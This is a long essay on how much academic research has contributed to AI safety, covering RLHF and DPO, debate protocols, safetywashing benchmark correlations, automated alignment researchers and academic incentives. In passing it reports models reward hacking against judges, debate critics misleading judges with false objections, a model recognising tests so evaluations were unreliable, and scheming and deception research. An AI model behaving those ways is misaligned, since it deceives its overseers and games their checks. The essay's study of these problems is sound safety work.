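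Six researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind brought these methods into alignment research with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). They presented it as a step towards solving misalignment, so it counts as explicit safety research. The paper cites ten earlier papers on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings. The researchers said their algorithm followed the same basic approach as two papers by Riad Akrour and colleagues, from 2012 and 2014, and that their way of questioning people closely followed a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli.

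Those earlier systems handled much simpler tasks. Akrour's group used rewards that were weighted sums of hand-chosen features, and Wilson's group tested its method with simulated human feedback. Christiano and colleagues used deep neural networks, paid contractors to make the comparisons, and tried Atari games and simulated robots with dozens of moving parts. They showed people clips of one or two seconds, whereas Akrour's group had shown whole attempts. Using shorter clips gave them about 100 times as many comparisons for less than ten times as much human time.

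With 700 comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight robot tasks, although the system had no access to the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were less consistent. The system improved at most of them, but with human feedback it never got past the first level of Q*bert. The method's most striking success was teaching a one-legged robot to do a backflip, for which nobody had written a reward function. The robot learned it from 900 comparisons, made in under an hour.

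People have to keep giving feedback during training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

Christiano and colleagues described their key contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), an outside review, described the work as an extension of earlier preference-based methods. Academics had therefore supplied the basic approach, the formula and the style of question. The safety researchers showed that combining these with deep reinforcement learning worked cheaply on hard tasks with real people. They put the cost of an Atari run at about $36 for labour and $25 for computing.

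### From robots to chat assistants

For a chat assistant, people compare two answers to the same prompt instead of two clips. Developers train a reward model on these choices, then use reinforcement learning to make the assistant produce answers that score well. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that RLHF has played a central part in getting language models to follow instructions.

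University researchers later simplified the method. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford removed both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. They started from the fact that RLHF normally tries to raise the reward without moving the model too far from its original version. The ideal result has a known form:

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

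π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives answer y, π(y) is the new probability, β sets how strongly training holds the model back, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Z is very hard to calculate, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt, and the preference formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Z therefore cancels:

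P(a preferred to b) = σ(β ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) − β ln(π(b)/π₀(b)))

If β is 1 and training has doubled the probability of answer a and halved that of b, the formula predicts that people will prefer a to b 80% of the time. Developers can adjust the language model directly until such predictions fit the choices people made.

Rafailov and colleagues reported that direct preference optimization performed similarly to or better than existing RLHF methods, with almost no tuning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as more stable and much simpler to implement. Its inventors left open how well it works on unfamiliar prompts and whether too much training makes the answers worse.

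Neither version can correct the judgements it learns from. People often prefer a flattering or persuasive answer to a true one, and developers increasingly use another AI system as the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) explains that long training against either kind of judge teaches a model to exploit the judge's errors, which is called reward hacking. The problem gets worse when the judge is less capable than the model. Human feedback is therefore useful for today's assistants but much less reliable for systems whose work people can't check.

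### A weak verifier and a strong prover

Computer scientists had studied a more abstract version of that problem since 1985, when two papers introduced interactive proofs. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a statement is true, and the verifier asks questions that a liar would probably get wrong.

Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, swaps them or not, shows them again and asks the friend whether she swapped them. If the balls are the same colour, the friend can only guess, and has about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times running. So 20 correct answers in a row would make her almost certain that the colours differ, even though she can't see the difference.

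In 1992, Adi Shamir published a proof that a verifier with modest computing power can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE this way. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But the method needs an exact mathematical description of the whole calculation. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) points out that tasks in AI safety often depend on human judgement, which has no such description, and that Shamir's result doesn't extend to them.

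Irving, Christiano and Amodei, all then at OpenAI, got round this in *AI safety via debate* (2018) by adding a second prover. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a person decides which said the most true and useful things. The debate is zero-sum, so each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below a million. Suppose Alice, one of the debaters, says there are 78,500. The judge can't count them, but can make Alice say how many are in each half of the range. If the two figures add up to her total, at least one of them must be wrong, and Bob, her opponent, points to it. Alice must then divide that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds, they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

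Irving and colleagues proved that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, even if the judge is a program with limited running time. Their proof is two sentences long and relies on a theorem in a standard textbook. Complexity theorists had studied arguments between competing provers in 1981 and 1997, though not as a way to train AI.

The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. With human judges, the method also depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which nobody can prove mathematically. The paper's only experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw just six pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose which pixels to reveal.

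### Flaws that nobody can find

Lying can be easier than refuting a lie. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows Bob that she is wrong but doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about one range but can't work out which, so he will probably challenge the wrong one. Safety researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments had arisen in experiments.

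*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces debates that an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation. However, the debaters must write out the complete argument, which may be extremely long.

A newer protocol, from Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues' *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), avoids this by having Bob instead estimate the probability that each of Alice's statements is true. Alice then picks one statement and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that statement until it reaches something a person can judge. If Alice got the direction right, her reward is larger the further off Bob's estimate was.

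In the example, Bob can say that each of the ten ranges has a 10% chance of containing a factor. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, so she will probably choose an empty range, where he is off by only 10 percentage points. If she divides that range into ten more, his error falls to about one point. So she gains very little by hiding a flaw she can't find herself.

The main theorem shows that if Alice lies, Bob can keep her average reward low without much more computing power than she has. If she is honest, she can win, but only if she can answer every smaller question in her argument and the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in those answers rarely change the conclusion. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the majority still holds when a sixth of all the studies turn out to be flawed. A long mathematical proof is much less stable, because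 one wrong step invalidates it. The protocol may therefore reject true claims that have only unstable arguments behind them. The bound on Bob's work also grows at least eightfold with each extra statement Alice can make in a round.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a judge must read in a debate where Alice writes out every step of a calculation and Bob names one that is wrong. For a calculation with a million steps, the judge needs to read only about 23 bits: 20 to find the step Bob named and three to check it. Like the 2018 theorem, this result assumes perfect debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes.

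Chen and colleagues, at MIT, doubt that developers can count on having two equally able debaters, one of them honest. They returned to a single prover and showed that spot checks can be enough if a few wrong human judgements wouldn't change the answer. If a prover had to misreport more than 10% of the judgements to support a false answer, checking 44 at random would give the verifier a 99% chance of catching a lie. The full method needs further steps to stop the prover changing its claims. Other researchers have proved that no single-prover method can cover every case.

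### Experiments with people and models

Early experiments with debate had mixed results. Short debates didn't help people answer questions about a text. Debate did help when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but without that advantage it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known science and technology, such as whether mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) raises safety concerns. Each judge chose between two statements before and after the debate, and about half the judges started with a mistaken view. For comparison, some judges instead questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one statement, which might be false.

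| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| One person | Single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Group of people | Debate, then weighted vote | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |

Debate clearly helped people more than a single adviser did. But there were only two statements to choose from, so 58% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing and much too low for an important decision. The result for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, though most other AI judges didn't gain much either.

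*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) suggests why AI judges differ so much. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Three of the five model pairs met both conditions. Liu and colleagues found that rhetorical tricks such as jargon and padding swayed human judges towards the side that used them.

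These experiments used debate to help a judge, but debate's inventors wanted to use it for training. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, its scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. When a critic also argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when they trained the model on the correct answers.

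The gain in accuracy was small and depended on a word limit for the critic. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote at length and won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. In a similar study by another group, accuracy rose but the critic learned to mislead the judge with false objections. Mathematics is also a convenient test because researchers can check the answers, but debate is meant for questions they can't check.

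Debate is therefore still experimental in 2026. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) lists four things a developer would have to show before relying on debate: that the AI has become good at debating, that good debating makes it mostly honest, that it will stay honest in use, and that its users can tolerate some errors. The theorems mainly help with the second, and only where their assumptions hold.

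### Who gets the credit

In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Leech credited inverse reinforcement learning and TAMER to academia, and listed debate among the explicit community's important results. Debate's inventors worked on safety at OpenAI, so his rule credits that community for debate and gives complexity theory no credit.

One reason to credit the source fields is that most of the parts already existed. The preference formula was 65 years old when Christiano and colleagues used it, and the proof of the 2018 debate theorem took two sentences because a textbook contained the hard part. There is also a case for crediting the people who saw how to use these parts, since they had been available for years. More than three decades passed between the first interactive proofs and the proposal to train AI through debate.

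Both can be right, since a result that needed two contributions depended on each of them. Problems arise when people try to divide the credit into shares that add up to 100%, because the shares depend on how contributors are grouped. Suppose everyone whose work was necessary for the 2017 method gets an equal share. Academia gets half if it counts as one contributor, but three-quarters if Bradley and Terry, Akrour's group and Wilson's group count separately.

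The two ideas differ in how far safety researchers had to take them. Academics were already trying to teach machines from people's preferences, and safety researchers made that approach work on a larger scale. The source field deserves much of the credit, though some critics think human feedback has done more to advance AI's capabilities than its safety. Safety researchers went further with debate, taking a theory about abstract computation and proposing to use it to train AI systems with human judges.

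The two groups have since become harder to tell apart. An early version of the prover-estimator theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen of Berkeley, with Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of the University of Texas at Austin, found the error and repaired the proof, and all three are now co-authors of the paper. The work has also begun to contribute ideas to complexity theory. Two university theorists, Ilan Newman and Mario Szegedy, co-wrote the study of how much a judge must read. It shows that for many problems, proving that the judge must read even slightly more than the known minimum would also settle a hard open question about how large a circuit must be to solve them.

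## What would have happened anyway, and what else the work sped up

Someone else might have found a method soon after its contributors did, so dividing up the credit for it doesn't show how much difference each of them made. The work may also have made AI more capable and so made its dangers arrive sooner. Anyone counting useful results has to allow for both possibilities.

A result's counterfactual contribution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose a monitoring method prevents 100 incidents a year, and without its inventor someone else would have found it six months later. The inventor's contribution is 50 incidents, however long the method stays in use. If nobody needs the method until two years after its invention, the inventor's contribution is zero, because someone else would have found it by then.

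### Would companies have found it anyway?

We can't observe what would have happened without a piece of research, so the evidence is indirect. The most convincing evidence is independent rediscovery. If two groups find the same method a year apart without knowing of each other's work, then without the earlier group the method would have arrived about a year later. But it is hard to be sure that the groups were independent, as the disputes over rediscovery in interpretability showed. Both groups may also depend on the same earlier academic work.

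The time from publication to use is harder to interpret. A long gap may mean that the method was ready well before anyone needed it, so a later discovery would have done just as well. But it may also mean that the method was far from obvious. Complexity theorists introduced interactive proofs 33 years before safety researchers proposed debate, and a company would have struggled to produce that theory on demand. A short gap shows that people wanted the method, but rivals were probably looking for it too.

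Commercial incentive is evidence that companies would have looked for a method, but not that they would have found it in time or shared it. In the comments on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, the commenter from the radiology clinics expected Google and Microsoft to put a lot of effort into aligning language models because of offensive output from Google's products and Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Leech thought that legal liability discourages harms short of extinction, and that the incentive to solve safety problems grows as AI becomes more capable, but he doubted that it would grow enough to deal with the largest risks. A company can lose customers over an offensive chatbot, but legal liability can't be enforced after a catastrophe that kills everyone. Academic work on everyday failures is therefore probably easier to replace than work on rare or distant ones.

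Companies would probably have had linear probes, simple classifiers that detect information in a network's internal activity, just as soon without Alain and Bengio's 2016 paper. Researchers studying language had already used similar methods in 2015. Safety researchers were using probes to look for deception by 2025, and Google DeepMind described its Gemini probes in 2026.

Leech's claim was about whole fields, though, so the question is what would have happened if no academic had tried probing before 2025. Linear classifiers are among the simplest tools in statistics, and DeepMind had a strong reason to look for a monitor that needed little compute, so a delay of months seems more likely than one of years. But the company would have lacked academics' findings on how probes can mislead, and might have trusted some bad ones. On these assumptions, academia made a real contribution to today's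 probes, but one worth much less than the probes' total value.

### Capability spillover

Capability spillover is the degree to which work that helps safety also makes AI more capable. The critic who doubted the value of formal methods wanted to judge research by differential progress, meaning whether it advances safety more than capabilities. The critic thought almost all explicit safety research passed this test and most mainstream research failed it, but asked for counterexamples to both claims.

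Suppose researchers need ten more years to learn how to make very capable AI safe, and companies need ten more years to build it. If a result saves the researchers six months and the companies nine, the companies will build the AI three months before researchers know how to make it safe. Leech's formula would still count that result as a contribution, because the formula has no term for the harm of speeding up the companies.

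Ben Garfinkel's point about the cleaning robot suggests that the two timetables aren't independent, because unsolved alignment problems can hold capabilities back until companies have a product they can sell. This is reassuring only to the extent that the alignment needed to sell a product would also prevent a catastrophe. The two kinds of alignment overlap a good deal for a cleaning robot that wrecks the furniture, but much less for a system that behaves well until it has the chance to do something terrible.

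Leech also thought that reducing investment in capabilities would be prohibitively hard, but that a large, credible academic field of alignment could replace some capabilities work. A researcher who moves from building larger models to a safety topic with some spillover may therefore still slow capabilities overall, which is easy to miss when judging one paper at a time.

Spillover also varies between topics. Hendrycks's post on safety research recommends working on honesty, which means that a model asserts only what it believes, rather than on truthfulness, which usually includes accuracy as well. Making a model more accurate also makes it more capable. Training a model not to seek power, by contrast, would restrict its options and probably make it slightly less capable. The post also separates the question of whether more capable models are safer in some respect from the question of whether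 research on that kind of safety makes models more capable.

### Do safety benchmarks measure capability?

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks, 2024) tested whether more capable models also score better on safety benchmarks. The title refers to presenting capability improvements as safety progress, whether or not anyone intends to mislead.

They took 26 chat models and 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and rescaled the scores so that every test had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most between models:

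capability score of model i = Σⱼ wⱼBᵢⱼ

Bᵢⱼ is model i's rescaled score on test j, and wⱼ is the weight of that test. This single number captured about 71% of the variation in the models' scores.

Next, they ranked the models by capability and by their scores on each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. When there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

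where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1. If there are four models and the top two swap places, the correlation is 0.8.

In the table, higher benchmark scores always mean safer behaviour, so a negative correlation means more capable models did worse. For calibration and images, Ren and colleagues measured capability by accuracy on a standard test.

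| Safety area | Benchmark or test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Matching human preferences | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Matching human preferences | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA and QuALITY | 0.78 and 0.89 |
| Older adversarial text | ANLI | 0.82 |
| Bias | Three benchmarks | −0.37 to 0.33 |
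| Calibration | Root-mean-square error | 0.20 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Three kinds of attack | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Resisting small changes to images | Projected gradient descent | −0.42 |
| Avoiding unethical behaviour in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not flattering users | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP | −0.88 to −0.81 |

The capability tests had an average pairwise correlation of 0.68, so MT-Bench behaves much like another capability test. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low.

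How researchers score a benchmark can matter as much as its subject. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. If one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, and another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, a common measure of calibration in which lower is better, is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second, because it also rewards accuracy. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

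Ren and colleagues concluded that around half the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability. They advised safety researchers to leave the properties these benchmarks measure to the people building more capable models, and to work on problems likely to persist. They also found that abstract arguments about alignment were a poor guide to which problems would persist. More capable models also contain more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, so Ren and colleagues did not conclude that capability makes AI safe.

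If a safety property reliably improves as models become more capable, companies will probably improve it whether or not academics work on it. But that correlation doesn't show whether academic research on the property also speeds up capabilities. For example, a technique that stops a model from repeating a common myth might not improve its mathematics, even if models that are good at mathematics also repeat fewer myths.

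### Criticisms and later tests

Some of the researchers discussed the study in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024). A reader called shash42 objected that the correlations describe past models rather than the benchmarks themselves. More capable models tend to be newer, so their developers may have given them more safety training. If developers started removing knowledge about weapons from their best models, the correlation for that benchmark could turn positive. Choosing different models to include could also change a correlation. One of the researchers, adamk, agreed that the correlations don't show causes and may not hold for future models, but defended them as a practical starting point.

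Another reader, nostalgebraist, pointed out that a strong correlation can accompany a tiny improvement. If safety scores rise from 50% to 51% as models become far more capable, ranking the models by score may give the same order as ranking them by capability, but no company could advertise the gain as a safety breakthrough. adamk accepted that the variation in scores matters too.

The result for scalable oversight is further limited because it relies on GPQA and QuALITY, sets of difficult questions that researchers use in oversight experiments. More capable models answer more of these questions correctly, but that doesn't show whether a method such as debate helps a weak judge supervise a strong model. The study also left out interpretability and anomaly detection, which had no well-established benchmarks, so it provides little evidence about the largest safety topic at the main conferences.

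Later tests used different benchmarks and newer models, so none is an exact replication. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. On one of them, in which models judge whether records of agents' actions are unsafe, scores correlated with those on a test of general knowledge at 0.71 under one scoring rule and 0.16 under another. The second correlation had been 0.85 when they had tested only nine models, which is a good reason to distrust correlations from small samples.

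Two other benchmarks suggest that greater capability improves some kinds of safety very little. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily AI agents behave unsafely, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular measure of general ability. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) compares models from the same developer. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability, but 0.09 points lower on avoiding physical and social harm.

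*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios and found that models that did well on one kind of alignment tended to do well on others. Capability, developers' safety training or both could explain this pattern. Size alone doesn't, because Mistral's largest model scored below its smallest. The later results support the finding that the relationship between capability and safety varies by kind of safety, but they don't support any fixed list of problems that more capable models will solve.

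### Was human feedback a net gain for safety?

Training on human feedback is a difficult case because it made AI both easier to direct and more useful. Critics say its benefits for capability were obvious from the start. Hendrycks warns in his post that learning people's preferences about tasks clearly spills over into capability because "humans prefer smarter models". Ren and colleagues list the related criticism that alignment with preferences is really "business alignment", since the preferences concern tasks like writing code and summarising documents. Human feedback also helped companies turn language models into products, which removed one of the obstacles Garfinkel describes.

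Its defenders distinguish a system's capability from its "aimability", meaning how easily people can direct it. They also warn that a system with an incomplete goal may push everything the goal leaves out to an extreme. Human feedback is one way to put more of what people want into the goal. adamk added that it would be good if training improved safety along with capability, and that human feedback might be expected to do this for truthfulness and offensive language. But the researchers found smaller and less consistent differences between models with and without chat training than they had expected.

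The benchmark results show that more capable models match human preferences better, but they can't settle the argument because they don't measure how much preference training sped up the development of capable models. Both the benefit and the harm also shrink once we account for what would have happened anyway. Academics were already working on preference learning before 2017, and companies had strong reasons to want it. If it would otherwise have arrived a year later, its inventors are responsible for one extra year of more manageable assistants and commercial growth, not for everything that followed. Human feedback almost certainly made today's assistants easier to control. Whether it reduced the risk from very capable AI depends largely on how much investment it brought forward, which none of these studies measured.

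### When AI systems can do the research

If an academic doesn't find a method, another person might, and now an AI system might too. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and power-seeking, in open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They reviewed published research, proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single graphics processor, and shared their results.

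Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If training raises a score from 40% to 70%, it closes half the gap to 100%. Each method's overall score combined its results from three to five benchmarks, and was zero if the method failed to improve any one of them. For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

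For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical safety research had up to eight hours each to propose methods. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

On deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, compared with an average of 20% for six people's ideas. This sets the best methods from long searches against typical human proposals, and Anthropic put the advantage over the best human idea at 20%. The people also couldn't test and revise their ideas, so Anthropic treats the results less as a direct comparison than as evidence that AI can find promising methods for people to refine. The automated figure for each failure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it.

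The best methods may also have reduced capability. They lowered instruction-following scores on all ten failures. The capability check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points, so it could rule out a collapse but not a moderate loss.

The agents relied heavily on published research. For power-seeking, 95% of their methods used preference training, mostly direct preference optimization, which was developed at Stanford. This also counts in favour of human feedback, since a method that grew out of it proved useful against a specific safety failure. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from a test on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. They ran each version only once, so the difference may be partly chance. Even without the review, Claude had presumably learned about many published methods during training.

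The experiment suggests that the next small variation on a known method has less counterfactual value, at least for failures researchers can already measure. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150, and giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results. The experiment doesn't show that earlier academic work was unnecessary, or that agents could have invented these methods without it.

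Academics may not remain the only source of original ideas. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a language model rated as novel, the winning methods for two failures received higher novelty ratings than the human ideas, though they generalised with mixed success. In an earlier experiment, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that agents outperformed people at working out how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

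The case for further academic work is stronger where nobody can yet measure success. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that people find hard to judge, and that agents have nothing to optimise against when a failure has no benchmark. Agents also need a variety of benchmarks, because methods developed on only one didn't generalise. An academic might now contribute more by finding a reliable way to measure a neglected failure, which automated researchers could then work to fix, than by proposing another way to reduce sycophancy.

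## Incentives, access, people and funding

If AI systems can make small improvements to known methods, academics may contribute most on problems that don't yet have a measure of success. But universities reward publication, and work on such problems is hard to publish. Companies also own the strongest models and most of the computing power. Universities do have experienced supervisors, freedom from commercial pressure and some public trust, though counting papers leaves out nearly all of this.

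### What gets published

A commenter on *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, an essay by a doctoral student in Amsterdam, described two ways to get a paper into a serious AI venue: show that something works, or use theory to explain an existing observation. Someone trying to align a fully autonomous AI with the interests of all humanity can't easily do either, because no such system exists to test. The commenter, who admitted to having little data, couldn't see how a student would publish enough on this to fill a dissertation, and thought new money would go instead to problems such as stopping chatbots from explaining how to make bombs.

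Suppose a student can choose between a project that will probably produce a paper every year and one with a 5% chance of solving a central problem in four years. The second may be worth far more to the world, but a student who needs publications to get a job would be unwise to choose it.

A reader called Simon made a similar complaint in the comments on *The role of academia in AI Safety*, an essay in favour of making safety a respected academic field. He thought academics choose questions that current systems can answer, and subproblems they can finish quickly, without trying to understand the main difficulty. The essay's author replied that some of this would be an improvement, since the field could hardly measure its progress, and cited Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, as someone who made a breakthrough in an academic way. Shannon did that work at Bell Labs, a company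 laboratory, so his example supports precise, published results more than universities.

Another commenter suggested that the safety community state the problems and academics solve them, following the example of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with an annual contest. AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, won the contest in 2012 and helped start the boom in deep learning. A reader called Steven doubted that academics were especially good at solving well-defined problems, saying that companies had made most of the progress on mechanistic interpretability. The author answered that universities had produced SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for estimating how much each input contributed to a prediction.

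A reader called Lukas suspected that, in a field without settled concepts, anyone who can reduce the problem to a clean exercise may already have done the hardest part. Such a reduction is sometimes possible, at least in part. In the work on debate, safety researchers turned a vague worry about supervision into theorems that university theorists could correct.

Research loses some of its usefulness when its author isn't thinking about existential risk, and these incentives affect how much. Vojta Kovařík put the loss at anywhere from 10% to 98%. It is probably small when the publishable problem is also the safety problem, as with attacks on a chatbot that people already use. It is probably much larger for research on systems that don't exist yet, because researchers have to study a substitute and may choose one that is easy to publish on.

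One commenter on the Amsterdam student's essay expected most academic safety research to be near-term, flawed or accidentally helpful to capabilities, but thought 0.05% of it might prove critical. That would be about 22 of the 45,000 articles in ETO's broad count. The commenter recommended that someone build a better way to find the few important papers. This recommendation doesn't depend on the percentage, which was a guess.

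### Computing power, access and speed

Transformer reports that less than a decade ago, a handful of graphics processors was enough to train a language model. By 2025 a leading model needed more than 100,000 of them, hundreds of millions of dollars and a team of expensive engineers. A university group with eight equivalent processors would need 34 years to do as many calculations as 100,000 do in a day. The average stipend for a computer science PhD is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff.

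Many safety experiments, though, need far less computing power than training a leading model does. Anthropic's automated researchers, for example, needed only one processor per trial. Access to the best models is harder to replace. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on those models. Some company employees reportedly have little more access than academics do, but believing that they have to join a company can still push researchers out of universities.

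Open-weight models, which anyone can download and study, reduce the gap in access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, July 2026) estimated that these models were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the capability. That is close enough for much interpretability research, but open-weight models help less when a problem first appears in the newest models. Apollo Research, for example, needed access to a Claude 4.6 model to discover that the model so often recognised it was being tested that the results weren't reliable evidence of alignment.

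Outsiders could test closed models without seeing trade secrets. Bengio and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the tester can't see the model's parameters and the developer can't see exactly which tests the tester runs. They say methods for building this exist, but someone still has to do the engineering and decide how much access each test requires. Until then, academics who want to study the newest closed models depend largely on the access companies choose to offer.

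Academic publishing is also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years elsewhere. Researchers mostly avoid this delay by posting their papers online before review. But posting early doesn't make up for poor reviewing. Some overworked academics have had ChatGPT do their reviews, a practice ICML has condemned.

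### Two communities that seldom read each other

In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside academia usually gave him for not publishing in academic venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it.

The first reason is the most worrying, because people who talk only to colleagues are unlikely to hear that someone else has already solved their problem or found a flaw in their method. The second is easier to fix, since an academic co-author can help with the writing. The third depends partly on how much time people think they have. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center told Transformer that someone who expects AGI within two years may feel they can't "be standing around writing".

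Many academics dismissed the field. Krueger said that until quite recently most of them considered alignment "very fringe", and Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Krueger also wrote that unsupported claims on LessWrong, the forum where many alignment researchers publish, led some established academics to think its users were confident because they knew so little. The Alignment Forum is harder to join because new members have to earn the trust of existing ones, and its moderators say working on alignment professionally isn't enough.

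Safety researchers overlooked academic work too. A commenter on *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* pointed out that academics had long received safety funding, for example at the University of York and through a US military research programme on autonomous systems. That research grew out of engineering, where specialists analyse hazards before an aircraft may fly, and few people in effective altruism had paid attention to it.

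This separation can keep each side from learning about the other's good work. A professor who reads only papers may never see a valuable result posted on a forum, and someone who reads only the forum may miss a useful method from aviation. Some of the academic work that Leech counted as relevant will therefore have helped nobody working on advanced AI.

### Supervision, independence and trust

Universities are good at training researchers, and the safety community needs more people who can train them. Applications to the MATS mentoring programme grew about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. A professor who supervises five students may add more to the field than one who writes five papers, but in a paper count, the students' later work goes towards their employers' totals.

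The benefit depends on what the students learn. A commenter on *The role of academia in AI Safety* expected graduate students to get better mentoring on average than people at non-profits or working alone, but thought most of them would spend their time on irrelevant problems. Shlegeris had similar doubts about academic advisers. But an adviser who knows nothing about existential risk can still teach a student to design a fair experiment, and the student can learn about alignment from someone else.

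Independence matters because companies have reasons to hide bad news. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. A former researcher there said the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. Professors don't need to clear their papers with such staff, although those who rely on company money or free access to models may still hesitate to offend the companies.

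Outside critics can also question the safety community's assumptions. One group of researchers compared studies of scheming by AI systems with ape-language research from about 50 years ago, when enthusiasm led people to read too much into the animals' behaviour. The researchers worried that a small, close-knit set of authors had written most of the scheming papers. They took the risk of scheming seriously and wanted better evidence for it.

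The argument that the public trusts academics more is weaker. Transformer cites a Pew Research Center survey in which a large majority of American adults were confident that scientists act in the public's interest. But the finding is about scientists in general, so it doesn't show that people would trust a professor's verdict on an AI model more than a non-profit's.

### Academics who took safety posts

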